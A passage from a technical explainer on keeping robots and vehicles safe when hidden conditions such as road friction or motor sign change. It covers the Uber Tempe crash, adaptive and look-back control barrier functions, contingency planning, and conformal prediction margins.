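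An average close to zero is hardly better. With a 51% belief in the normal gain, the average is 0.02, and a controller that has to move 1 m divides by 0.02 and commands 50 m. At 49%, the average is −0.02 and the command becomes −50 m. Motor limits would cap the command, but a change of two percentage points in the belief would still reverse its direction.

Choosing the more probable sign avoids the meaningless average and works perfectly when the choice is right. When it's wrong, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) calculate in *BAPR* that the applied command misses the intended one by twice its size on every affected channel. Feedback then amplifies the mistake. Suppose the cart should stay 10 m from the wall, a gust pushes it 1 m closer, and the controller corrects half of any deviation at each step. With the right sign, the deviation shrinks to 0.5 m, 0.25 m and so on. With the wrong sign, each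 correction pushes the cart towards the wall and is larger than the last, so the deviation grows to 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 m, and the cart hits the wall on the sixth step. The wrong sign has raised the effective L_s in the Lipschitz bound from 0.5 to 1.5.

Learned policies have the same difficulty. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare it to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the other way. They argue that no valid compromise may exist between two opposite control laws, and that small errors in inferring the context from short, noisy windows of data can select the wrong one. Their benchmark includes simulated robots with reversed or swapped motor channels. In their method, one network infers the context from recent transitions, and a second uses it to generate some of the policy's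 weights. The context can then multiply the policy's internal signals, so a reversal is easy to represent.

On contexts outside the training range, this method scored 58.1% better on average than domain randomization, which trains one policy across many contexts without identifying the current one. It also scored 11.5% better than a policy given the true context as an extra input. Knowing the correct context is therefore not always enough, because the policy must also be able to turn that knowledge into opposite actions. The method passes on a single context vector rather than a belief, so one estimate can work even here if it represents one of the real regimes. However, each context lasted a whole episode, so the benchmark didn't test a motor reversing mid-task.

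### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

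The hidden condition in this case was what the detected object would do next. The system gave each object one label at a time: vehicle, bicyclist, pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its label and from its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using those earlier positions. It could then assign an object newly labelled "bicycle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, even if the object had been moving across the road. The system treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

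| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
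| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 s before impact, the system never predicted that she would enter the car's path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, directly links the repeated changes of label to the system's failure to predict her path.

The delay left the car too little room to stop. The system capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking at 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a car at 20 m/s stops in about 42 m. The car was still 74 m from the point of collision 3.9 s before impact, but only about 22 m away when the system detected the danger, 1.2 s before impact.

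The system then suppressed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake fully just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

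The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator rather than to the labels. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

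A probability for each label also would not have solved the problem by itself. The system assigned vehicles and bicycles goals along the lane, and it assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict that a pedestrian there would cross only if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously. The record of the pedestrian's movement was the best evidence that she was crossing, and it would have been useful under any label.

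After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The NTSB reports that Uber then replayed the recorded sensor data through the new version. In this simulation, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 s before impact. The new version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

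## Enforcing safety under every regime that remains plausible

Uber's software predicted one path at a time, using whichever label the object had at that moment. A safety filter can instead check each command against several regimes and allow it only if it is safe in all of them. The designer has to choose a set of regimes broad enough to include the true one, but not so broad that the machine can hardly move.

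### Fixed margins and shrinking margins

A robust control barrier function uses a fixed list of everything the designer considers possible. Suppose the cart stands 10 m from the wall on a floor that may push it up to 1 m per step in either direction. With α = 0.2, it must still be at least 8 m away after the next step. To guarantee this under the worst push, the filter lets the cart approach by only 1 m instead of 2 m. At distance d the limit is 0.2d − 1, which reaches zero at 5 m. Even on a level floor, the cart would therefore never get closer than 5 m.

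*Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) gives the continuous-time version. The filter needs a command u for which

L_f h + L_g h · u + α(h) ≥ ‖L_p h‖ w̃

The first two terms are the rate at which h changes under the machine's own dynamics and the command, and α(h) is the rate at which the barrier allows h to decline. The right-hand side is the fastest rate at which a disturbance of size w̃ can reduce h. The bound w̃ doesn't depend on measurements, so the filter is as conservative after an hour of calm as in a storm. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) also reviews a variant that uses an estimate of the current disturbance. This variant is much less conservative, but its safety again depends on a point estimate.

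Robust adaptive barrier functions start with a wide margin and narrow it as data come in. The filter of Lopez and colleagues keeps the state where

h(x, θ̂) ≥ ½ ϑᵀ Γ⁻¹ ϑ

Here ϑ is the largest possible error in each parameter and Γ is the adaptation gain. With a single parameter the margin is ϑ²/(2Γ), so halving the possible error cuts the margin to a quarter. A larger gain also reduces the margin, but it makes the estimate change faster, which can cause trouble of its own. The estimate follows the rule

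dθ̂/dt = Γ Δ(x) (∂h/∂x)ᵀ

where Δ describes how the parameters enter the dynamics. This rule contains no prediction error. It moves the estimate only towards values that make the model more pessimistic about h, and set-membership identification does the actual learning by narrowing ϑ.

Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft pulling up into a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50° per second and two unknown aerodynamic parameters. The bounds on the parameters narrowed by 63.0% and 90.5%, and the aircraft could use 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. In a second manoeuvre, a slow pitch oscillation of ±20°, the bounds narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion excited the pitch rate too little.

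A wide fixed margin can make a ride rougher. Liu and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another vehicle without knowing its own air drag or the other vehicle's speed. Their adaptive filter and a worst-case filter both kept the gap, but the worst-case filter reacted later and braked harder from about the seventh second onwards.

These adaptive guarantees hold only if the context stays constant. After a long dry stretch, the car would reach the ice with its narrowest safety margin of the day.

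### LBA-CBF step by step

AL-Sunni and colleagues published look-back adaptive control barrier functions (LBA-CBF) in October 2026. The filter combines their model bank with one barrier constraint for each regime that remains plausible.

1. The designer fills the bank with candidate values of θ from a grid over physically reasonable ranges, from earlier measurements or from a list of known operating modes.
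2. At each step, the program updates every candidate's score E_j, the sum of its squared prediction errors over the recent window. It adds the newest error and subtracts the oldest, so a longer window costs no extra computation. It also weights each component of the state by the usual size of its recent errors, so that metres and radians count comparably.
3. It keeps every candidate with E_j ≤ E_min + η, where E_min is the best score and η is the tolerance.
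4. For each retained candidate, it writes down the barrier condition H_j(u) ≥ 0 that would apply if that candidate were true.
5. It picks the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies all these conditions, by solving a quadratic program if they are linear in u.

Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall and two models remain plausible. Its motor works either normally or backwards, so a command a puts it 10 + a or 10 − a metres from the wall. Staying at least 8 m away requires a ≥ −2 under the first model and a ≤ 2 under the second, and the filter enforces both. If the controller commands a 5 m move away from the wall, the filter cuts it to 2 m, whereas the averaged model with zero gain let the full 5 m through. The cart then ends up at 12 m or 8 m, which shows whether the motor works normally or backwards.

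### From best fit to worst case

The tolerance η determines how many regimes the filter must account for. Suppose the car's bank contains dry road (0.8), gravel (0.5) and ice (0.2), and the window holds ten readings. The next table gives the scores as average icy readings replace dry ones in the window. It leaves out sensor noise, which adds the same amount to every score on average.

| Icy readings in the window | Score of dry road | Score of gravel | Score of ice | Kept with η = 0 | Kept with η = 1.8 |
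|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.60 | Dry | Dry, gravel |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 2.88 | Dry | Dry, gravel |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 2.52 | Gravel | All three |
| 7 | 2.52 | 0.90 | 1.08 | Gravel | All three |
| 8 | 2.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Ice | Gravel, ice |

With η = 0, the filter uses only the best fit. From the third to the seventh reading, the best fit is gravel, although the car never drives on gravel. Without gravel in the bank, the best fit would have switched to ice at the sixth reading, so adding that model delayed the point estimate's switch to ice.

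Now let the filter brake as soon as the stopping distance under any retained model exceeds the distance to the obstacle.

| Tolerance | Usually kept on dry road | Top speed on dry road with 60 m of view | Icy readings before braking | Highest speed at which the car can meet ice and still stop in 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dry | 30.7 m/s | 8 | 13.9 m/s |
| 1.8 | Dry, gravel | 24.3 m/s | 3 | 14.8 m/s |
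| Large enough for the whole bank | All three | 15.3 m/s | 0 | 15.3 m/s |

At the largest tolerance, the filter is an ordinary worst-case filter over the bank. At intermediate tolerances, the designer trades some speed on dry road for an earlier reaction to ice. With η = 1.8, noise also causes false alarms by making ice plausible in about one in 18 dry-road windows.

The middle setting can also allow a collision. A car travelling at the full 24.3 m/s on dry road will hit the obstacle if it is 60 m past the start of the ice, no matter how quickly the filter restores ice to the list.

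### What the safety theorem requires

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the machine stays in the safe set at every step if it starts there and four conditions hold. Their proof shows that if the filter retains a model at least as conservative as the true dynamics, any command that passes the safety test under that model also passes it under the true dynamics.

The bank must therefore always contain such a model, meaning a candidate j with H_j(u) ≤ H_true(u) for every permitted command u. It doesn't have to be the true model. For a braking car, a model of ice can stand in for any surface with more grip. The condition is much harder to meet when the unknown quantity multiplies the command and the command can have either sign. Suppose the cart's motor runs backwards at 80% strength and the bank contains only gains of +1 and −1. The +1 model is too optimistic about positive commands and the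 −1 model is too optimistic about negative ones, so neither qualifies. The designer could add a candidate with a gain of −1 and an extra 1 m push towards the wall, which is pessimistic enough for all commands up to 5 m.

The filter must also retain that model, which requires η to be at least the gap between its score and the best score. For the car, the ice model's gap is 3.60 when the tyres first touch ice, then 2.88, 2.16 and 1.62 after one, two and three icy readings. The controller can't compute the necessary η online, because that requires already knowing that the car is on ice, and AL-Sunni and colleagues choose it by experiment. The only value that a controller can compute and that is guaranteed to be large enough is the gap between the best and worst scores, which keeps every model in the bank.

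A third condition is feasibility, meaning that at least one permitted command must pass every test. Suppose the cart with the unknown motor also rolls 3 m towards the wall at each step. From 10 m, a safe command a must satisfy 7 + a ≥ 8 if the motor is normal and 7 − a ≥ 8 if it is reversed. The first means a ≥ 1 and the second a ≤ −1, so no command is safe in both regimes, even though each has safe commands.

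The last condition applies when a command takes more than one step to affect h, so the filter must chain several barrier functions. The intermediate functions can depend on the context, but a regime transition must not by itself turn any of them from non-negative to negative. For the car, the stopping-distance margin is one such function. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, it drops from 34.5 m to −41.9 m when the tyres touch the ice, and no filter can correct that afterwards. If the designer builds the barrier from distance alone, the same problem appears as infeasibility, because the barrier requires more braking than ice allows.

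### The quadrotor simulation

AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend through five gates to a goal. Each gate was an 84 cm gap between round obstacles, and the gates alternated between left and right. A sideways wind of 0.07 N reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload added 30% to the mass. The nominal controller flew straight at the goal, so the safety filter did all the obstacle avoidance.

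The bank held 11,341 models, none with the true payload, drag or sideways wind. The window covered five steps, or 0.1 s. With a positive tolerance, the filter typically kept a few dozen models, and more when recent data made them harder to tell apart.

The quadrotor flew from the same 26 random starting points with each method. A run succeeded if the quadrotor reached the goal without a collision. The last column gives the sum of the squared changes the filter made to the nominal commands, averaged over the 13 starting points from which all methods succeeded, not counting methods that never succeeded.

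| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Succeeded | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, given the true context | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.2 |
| LBA-CBF, η = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42.6 |
| LBA-CBF, η = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32.7 |
| LBA-CBF, η = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.6 |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% | 395.2 |
| ℒ₁ adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% | 61.1 |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% | 73.4 |
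| Robust, fixed bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% | – |

The robust filter's safety record means little, because the vehicle climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and never returned. The filter also hardened only the barrier condition on total thrust against wind and drag, not the one on tilt. A more careful robust design might do better, so this result doesn't show how much performance worst-case safety has to give up.

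The three adaptive filters were also at a disadvantage because they modelled everything unknown as an extra force on the vehicle. With 30% more mass, each newton of thrust produces only 77% of the expected acceleration, so the extra force that would explain the motion changes with every command. LBA-CBF's bank included the payload as a parameter. AL-Sunni and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete designs, and part of LBA-CBF's lead may come from this better model of the vehicle rather than from the look-back window.

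Every collision of the adaptive filters also came after the solver had failed near an obstacle. In all the cases that AL-Sunni and colleagues examined, it failed because no permitted command satisfied all the constraints. The program then applied the nominal command, which steered straight for the goal. A better fallback might have prevented some of these crashes. The robust adaptive filter failed in only three of 26 runs, too few failures to rank it reliably below LBA-CBF on safety, although it needed about nine times as much correction.

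The results for η = 0 are the most relevant to choosing between one estimate and several. With this setting, the filter enforces safety only for the best-fitting model, yet it still succeeded from every start. The safety theorem doesn't explain this success, because nothing ensures that the best-fitting model is pessimistic. On this course, a point estimate based only on the last tenth of a second of data was good enough.

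Retaining more models increased the distance to the obstacles when AL-Sunni and colleagues tested it on the original course and on random variants with shifted gates. The median closest approach was 16.7 cm with η = 0, 21.0 cm with 0.01 and 26.7 cm with 0.05, compared with 15.2 cm for the oracle. Raising η from 0 to 0.01 increased clearance in 81% of paired runs, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 did so in 94%. Surprisingly, the larger sets also needed less total correction. Extra constraints may make the vehicle steer earlier and more gently, which would lower the sum of squared corrections, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

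Computation was fast enough on a laptop processor, where updating the 11,341 scores took 0.95 ms and a bank of 78,125 models took 6.9 ms. The choice of parameters in the bank mattered more than the number of models. Prediction error stayed high with five models and fell when the bank grew to 25 by including payload as a parameter. Adding more parameters helped little with windows of five steps or more.

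### Tests on real vehicles

The hardware tests compared LBA-CBF only with the same controller using a fixed model. On a palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotor, the bank held 250,000 combinations of horizontal force and the window covered three steps. When a fan pushed the hovering vehicle towards an obstacle, it crashed after about 8 s with the fixed-model filter. With LBA-CBF, it hovered for more than twice as long without violating the barrier. In eight flights past the obstacle to a goal, LBA-CBF never violated the barrier, while the fixed-model filter violated it in six.

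LBA-CBF also kept the vehicle safe with the swinging payload, before AL-Sunni and colleagues cut the rope. They could not repeat the cut with the fixed model because it had already violated the constraint with the load attached.

The small race car used the best-fitting of 10,000 tyre models inside a model predictive controller (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out only the first command. It completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model, the car left the track and crashed on both sets, even though AL-Sunni and colleagues had fitted that model to data from rubber tyres. The tyres stayed the same within each run, so the car didn't face a sudden loss of grip.

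All these vehicles used η = 0. The tests are good evidence that a model bank can update a point estimate fast enough for real machines, but they don't show whether retaining several models makes real machines safer.

### Plans that branch

LBA-CBF looks for one command that is safe in every retained regime. A planner can be less cautious if it accounts for the information the car will soon gain. It can plan a short common stretch followed by a separate continuation for each regime, so only the common stretch has to suit all of them.

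Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, tested this on a real Volkswagen GTI. At each step, the controller computed two plans of about twelve seconds. One followed the lane on snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the other only had to keep the car on the road if the surface was ice, with a coefficient of 0.10. Both plans had to begin with the same steering command, so the emergency plan always remained available and the controller didn't have to choose between the two in advance. The method needs no probability of ice, which the researchers consider an advantage because road friction may not have a well-defined distribution.

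On snow, the car entered the left turn wider than necessary and then returned to its lane. On polished ice, the car with the ordinary controller followed the centre line, lost control, slid through the road boundary and regained grip only on the snow beyond. With the contingency controller, it ended up 20 cm beyond the road edge. Tests on real ice are rare, but this one compares single drives and so doesn't give a failure rate. The controller could only steer, and Alsterda and colleagues note that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. Contingency planning took 11 ms on average, compared with 4.5 ms for the ordinary controller. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) later applied the idea to a full-size car avoiding an obstacle that suddenly appears.

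Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, add probabilities. Their planner minimises

Σ_m p(m) · cost of branch m

where p(m) is the current belief in regime m. All branches share their commands until the branching time. The safety constraints apply on every branch, however improbable it is, so the probabilities affect only comfort and speed.

The car is travelling at 15 m/s, with an obstacle 60 m ahead and possibly ice under its tyres. A plan for ice alone could brake evenly at about 1.9 m/s² until the car stops. If the car will identify the surface in 0.3 s, it still can't hold its speed until then, because it would have 55.5 m left and need 57.3 m to stop on ice. Braking at 0.8 m/s² during those 0.3 s is just enough to keep a stop on ice possible. This slows the car by 0.24 m/s, and it can drive on if the road is dry.

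Phiquepal and Toussaint tested the method on a simulated car driving past pedestrians who might cross. They compared it with a planner that prepared to stop for every uncertain pedestrian and with one that knew in advance who would cross. They used a combined penalty for deviating from the desired speed and for accelerating or braking hard.

| Pedestrians per km, share who cross | Cost: worst case / tree / full knowledge | Average speed in m/s: worst case / tree / full knowledge |
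|---|---|---|
| 20, 5% | 65.9 / 30.8 / 15.5 | 7.8 / 10.7 / 12.6 |
| 20, 25% | 89.8 / 73.5 / 68.3 | 5.8 / 7.5 / 8.3 |
| 80, 5% | 103.1 / 66.4 / 48.3 | 4.3 / 7.1 / 9.9 |
| 80, 25% | 127.6 / 115.7 / 115.2 | 2.9 / 3.9 / 4.2 |

The trees help most when the danger is possible but unlikely. When many pedestrians cross, even a planner with full knowledge has to drive slowly. The planner used two branches on the quieter road and five on the busier one, though two gave much of the benefit there.

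The weak point is the assumption that the hidden condition becomes known at the branching time. In the earlier braking model, braking at 0.8 m/s² looks the same on ice as on dry road, so the car would need another source of information to tell them apart. Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge that their planner cannot choose actions to gain information.

If the controller identifies the surface late, the car can keep braking, because braking is safe on both surfaces. The rolling cart with the unknown motor has no such option. From 16 m, a zero command takes it to 13 m, which just satisfies the barrier's limit of 12.8 m. This command passes a tree's check, because either motor could keep the cart safe from 13 m once the controller has identified its sign. But a zero command reveals nothing about the sign, so at 13 m the sign is still unknown and no command is safe in both regimes. A command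 of 0.2 m would also have been permitted at 16 m, and with accurate sensors it would have revealed the sign.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

A plausible set treats a regime with a probability of 4% like one with 40%. If the controller has a posterior it trusts, it can instead limit the probability of a violation:

Pr[h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)] ≥ 1 − τ

where τ is the accepted risk. Suppose the cart is rolling from 10 m, and the controller believes with 96% probability that its motor works normally. With τ = 5%, it may ignore the reversed motor. The smallest command that passes is 1 m away from the wall, which leaves the cart at 8 m if the belief is right and at 6 m if it is wrong. With τ = 1%, both regimes count and no command passes. Accepting a stated risk can thus restore feasibility where a hard constraint finds no solution.

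The rule limits how often a violation occurs but not how severe it is. A 6 m command would also pass at τ = 5%, even though it would leave the cart 1 m from the wall if the motor were reversed. The filter picks the passing command nearest to the nominal one, so an aggressive nominal controller leads to an aggressive command.

With two regimes, the calculation is a simple sum. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which uses a belief about a moving object, calls such a constraint intractable for general non-Gaussian beliefs. Its controller uses a finite number of samples from the belief, which can easily miss a rare regime. If ice has a probability of 1%, 50 samples include no ice 61% of the time.

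A designer can also enforce the barrier for every model in a credible set, a group of models that together have most of the posterior probability. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) gives conditions under which the machine then stays safe with at least the set's total posterior probability. LBA-CBF is similar but uses a score instead of a posterior to choose which models to keep. But a guarantee for a fixed, unknown θ doesn't cover later changes in θ. With a hazard rate of 0.01 per step, a 100-step run has a 63% chance of at least one regime change.

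### When the filter is too cautious

Filters that protect against every plausible regime can make a machine useless, which tempts its operators to switch the filter off.

Learning only partly answers this objection. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control*, note that earlier adaptive barrier functions stop being overly conservative only if the system is persistently excited. They instead run a reference model, an idealised copy of the machine, alongside the real machine. The filter keeps the reference model safe, with a buffer that depends on the gap between the model and the machine. As the controller learns to follow the reference, the gap and the buffer shrink to zero, even if the parameter estimates never become correct.

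This might suit changing regimes better than a set that only shrinks, because after a change the gap would grow again and widen the buffer. However, Fisher and colleagues prove safety only for constant parameters, and the buffer could widen only after the machine had started to deviate.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) ties the learning rule to the safety margin. For systems that are linear in their unknown parameters, it proves that its filter permits every command that a comparable robust filter permits, and possibly more, without requiring persistent excitation. This addresses the concern that adaptation may make a filter even more restrictive, but permitting more commands helps only while the assumptions behind the result hold.

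With LBA-CBF, the designer limits excess caution mainly through the choice of tolerance and bank. The bank can include every conceivable disaster without harm as long as recent data can rule most of them out. Friction readings taken at constant speed can't rule them out, so it is reasonable for the car to stay slow until it tests its brakes.

### When no command passes

Infeasibility is more serious because it tends to occur close to an obstacle, and the theorem no longer applies. A larger tolerance makes infeasibility more likely because it retains more models, which add constraints. When the problem is infeasible, the outcome depends on the fallback, and the nominal command is a poor choice because the filter has just rejected it.

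One alternative is to choose the command with the smallest worst-case shortfall. For the cart rolling from 10 m with an unknown motor, that command is zero. It leaves the cart at 7 m under either motor, 1 m short of the barrier's limit but well clear of the wall. Any other command leaves a larger shortfall under one of the two motors.

A backup controller can help before the situation becomes critical. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş and van Wijk (2026) predict where the system would go if a controller already certified as safe took over, and base their constraints on that prediction. They estimate the unknown parameters, bound the error in each estimate and tighten the constraints to allow for it. The method keeps commands within their limits and covers uncertainty in how commands act on the system, which the additive-force models in the quadrotor test left out.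 Its safety guarantee covers a sudden change only if the error bounds still hold afterwards.

The car can use straight-line braking below 1.96 m/s² as a backup on either surface, if it is slow enough to stop within the distance it can see. The rolling cart has no backup that works with both motors at 10 m from the wall, so it has to test its motor while it is still more than 15 m away, where small commands of either sign are safe.

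## Setting safety margins from measured prediction error

LBA-CBF needs a list of candidate models. Few engineers could write down the equation for how a fried egg slides off a robot's spatula, let alone list its possible parameters. Robots that do such tasks rely on dynamics learned from data, so their safety filters have to allow for a model that may be wrong in unknown ways. One solution is to measure the model's past prediction error and keep a safety margin of that size.

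### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a neural network predicts that the car stops from 20 m/s in 25.5 m. The engineers kept 19 test stops out of the training data, and they note how much further than predicted the car travelled in each. In the three worst stops, the excess was 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9 m. Split conformal prediction (the data are split into a training part and a calibration part) sorts the n held-out errors in ascending order and uses the one with rank

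⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the margin, where α is the accepted miss rate. With n = 19 and α = 0.05, the rank is 19, so the margin is 1.9 m and the car allows 27.4 m for a stop.

This works because each of the 20 stops, the 19 old ones and the next one, is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the next one does is 1 in 20. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the network, but a poor network needs a wider margin.

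But the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A regime transition breaks this assumption. If the 19 stops were on dry road and the next one is on ice, the car needs 101.9 m to stop, and the error is 76.4 m, forty times the margin.

Adding icy stops to the calibration data helps only if there are enough of them. If 40 of 1,000 held-out stops were on ice, the 951st smallest error, which sets the margin, still comes from one of the 960 dry stops. The margin stays at about 2 m, and the bound still holds at its target rate overall, although it fails on every icy stop. With 60 icy stops, the 951st smallest error comes from an icy stop, and the margin rises to about 76 m on every road.

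Consecutive time steps aren't exchangeable either, because each resembles the one before. Engineers can instead treat a whole drive as one data point and record only its largest error. This also covers changes in the middle of a drive, provided they are as common in the calibration drives as in later ones. A 5% bound then requires at least 19 drives instead of 19 time steps.

### Letting the margin follow the errors

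Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the accepted miss rate after every prediction:

α′ = α + γ (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller α gives a wider margin.

Take a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.05, with α also at 0.05. After one miss,

α′ = 0.05 + 0.05 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.0025

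and the margin moves from the 95th percentile of the stored errors to the 99.75th. Each prediction within the margin raises α by 0.0025, so it takes 19 of them to cancel one miss.

Suppose the car brakes fully on ice while its network still predicts dry-road braking. The one-step speed error of 0.59 m/s is far larger than any of the 1,000 dry-road errors in memory. After this first miss, the new percentile sets the margin at the largest dry-road error, so the second prediction misses too. The second miss lowers α to −0.045, and the method sets an infinite margin whenever α is zero or less. No command can pass with an infinite margin, so the car has to use its fallback.

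The method's main attraction is a guarantee that needs no exchangeability. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, restate it as a limit on how far the share of misses over T steps can differ from the target:

(max{target, 1 − target} + γ) / (γT)

For the numbers above, the bound is 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps, so between 3% and 7% of the predictions miss. The bound is too loose to be useful over short periods. A car that brakes fully from the first metre of ice reaches the obstacle in 3.7 s, or about 37 steps, and the bound allows 21 misses in that time.

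The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses happen. Fifty misses in 1,000 steps meet a 5% target exactly, even if all 50 come directly after the car reaches the ice. That run of misses would last 5 seconds, which is more time than the car has. A run that long can't happen with γ = 0.05, because the margin becomes infinite first, but designers often want a smaller γ to keep the margin steady. With γ = 0.001 and an hour of dry-road errors in memory, the margin first covers the icy error after 52 misses in a row.

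A useless margin can also satisfy the guarantee. A margin that is infinite for 19 steps and zero for the next has a miss rate of 5%, regardless of road conditions.

### Adaptive Shielding

The method of Kwon and colleagues, Adaptive Shielding, combines an adaptive margin with an inferred context. Its function encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions:

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

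The functions g are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes, and they stay fixed during use. The weights b are the fitted coefficients that the policy also receives. At each step, the shield works as follows.

1. If the robot is further from every obstacle than a preset distance, it carries out the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
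3. It gives each action the score "predicted clearance − 2LΓ". Γ is the conformal margin for the prediction error, and L limits how fast the clearance can change with position. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacles.
4. It picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest one.

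The shield predicts a state from a point estimate of the context, the weights b, and places the error bound around that state. It never computes what the same action would do in a different context. If ice makes an action dangerous, the margin reflects this only after ice has caused prediction errors. The preset distance in step 1 has a similar weakness, because it assumes a limit on how far the robot can move in one step, and a change in the dynamics can raise that limit.

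Kwon and colleagues tested Adaptive Shielding on two simulated robots with four tasks each, such as reaching a goal without touching obstacles. In training, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The test on unseen parameters used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. Six rival methods received the true parameters, while Adaptive Shielding inferred them.

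The full method achieved high returns with few violations on the unseen parameters in all four tasks, according to plotted averages of three trained policies per method. Two of the other methods also had few violations but earned lower returns. During training, the full method penalizes actions with a high expected long-term cost, and the shield without this penalty tended to do less well. The extra computation made episodes take 5% to 45% longer.

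The results within the training range are less convincing. Kwon and colleagues compared the full method with the same learning algorithm without the shield or the penalty, varying how many candidate actions the shield drew. The full method reduced violations in 19 of the 32 combinations of robot, task and number of candidates. The violation rate fell from 2.50% to between 1.96% and 2.34% in one goal-reaching task, but rose from 1.69% to as much as 2.43% in one button-pressing task. Kwon and colleagues attribute the uneven results mainly to large prediction errors, which widen the margin and can also make the scores misleading.

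The safety theorem limits the average violation rate to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε is the share of steps at which no action passes. If δ is 2%, as in the experiments, and ε is 10%, the limit is 11.8%. The proof assumes that the margin holds with probability 1 − δ at every step, but the adaptive update guarantees that rate only as a long-run average.

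The hidden parameters change only between episodes, and the shield collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode before applying the conformal margin. The robot therefore has the least protection just after its context changes.

### Lowering the safety value when predictions fail

Many robots work from camera images, in which "clearance" isn't a number that anyone can read off. A world model compresses the images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next z for each action. Engineers can then train a safety value V inside this model:

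V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

where ℓ(z) measures how far the present state is from failure. V is thus the worst margin that the robot would meet on its best possible course. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. A safety filter lets an action through if the predicted next state has a high enough V, and otherwise hands control to a fallback policy. If the model is too optimistic about the dynamics, V will be too.

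Cao and Bansal correct V with the errors that the robot observes.

1. After each step, the program compares the predicted latent state with the one it infers from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recorded errors into a radius, up to a fixed cap.
3. The program searches all latent states within this radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest V.
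4. The filter uses that lowest value instead of the value at the predicted state.

At the start of a run, when the program has few error measurements, the radius equals the cap. It shrinks if the predictions prove accurate.

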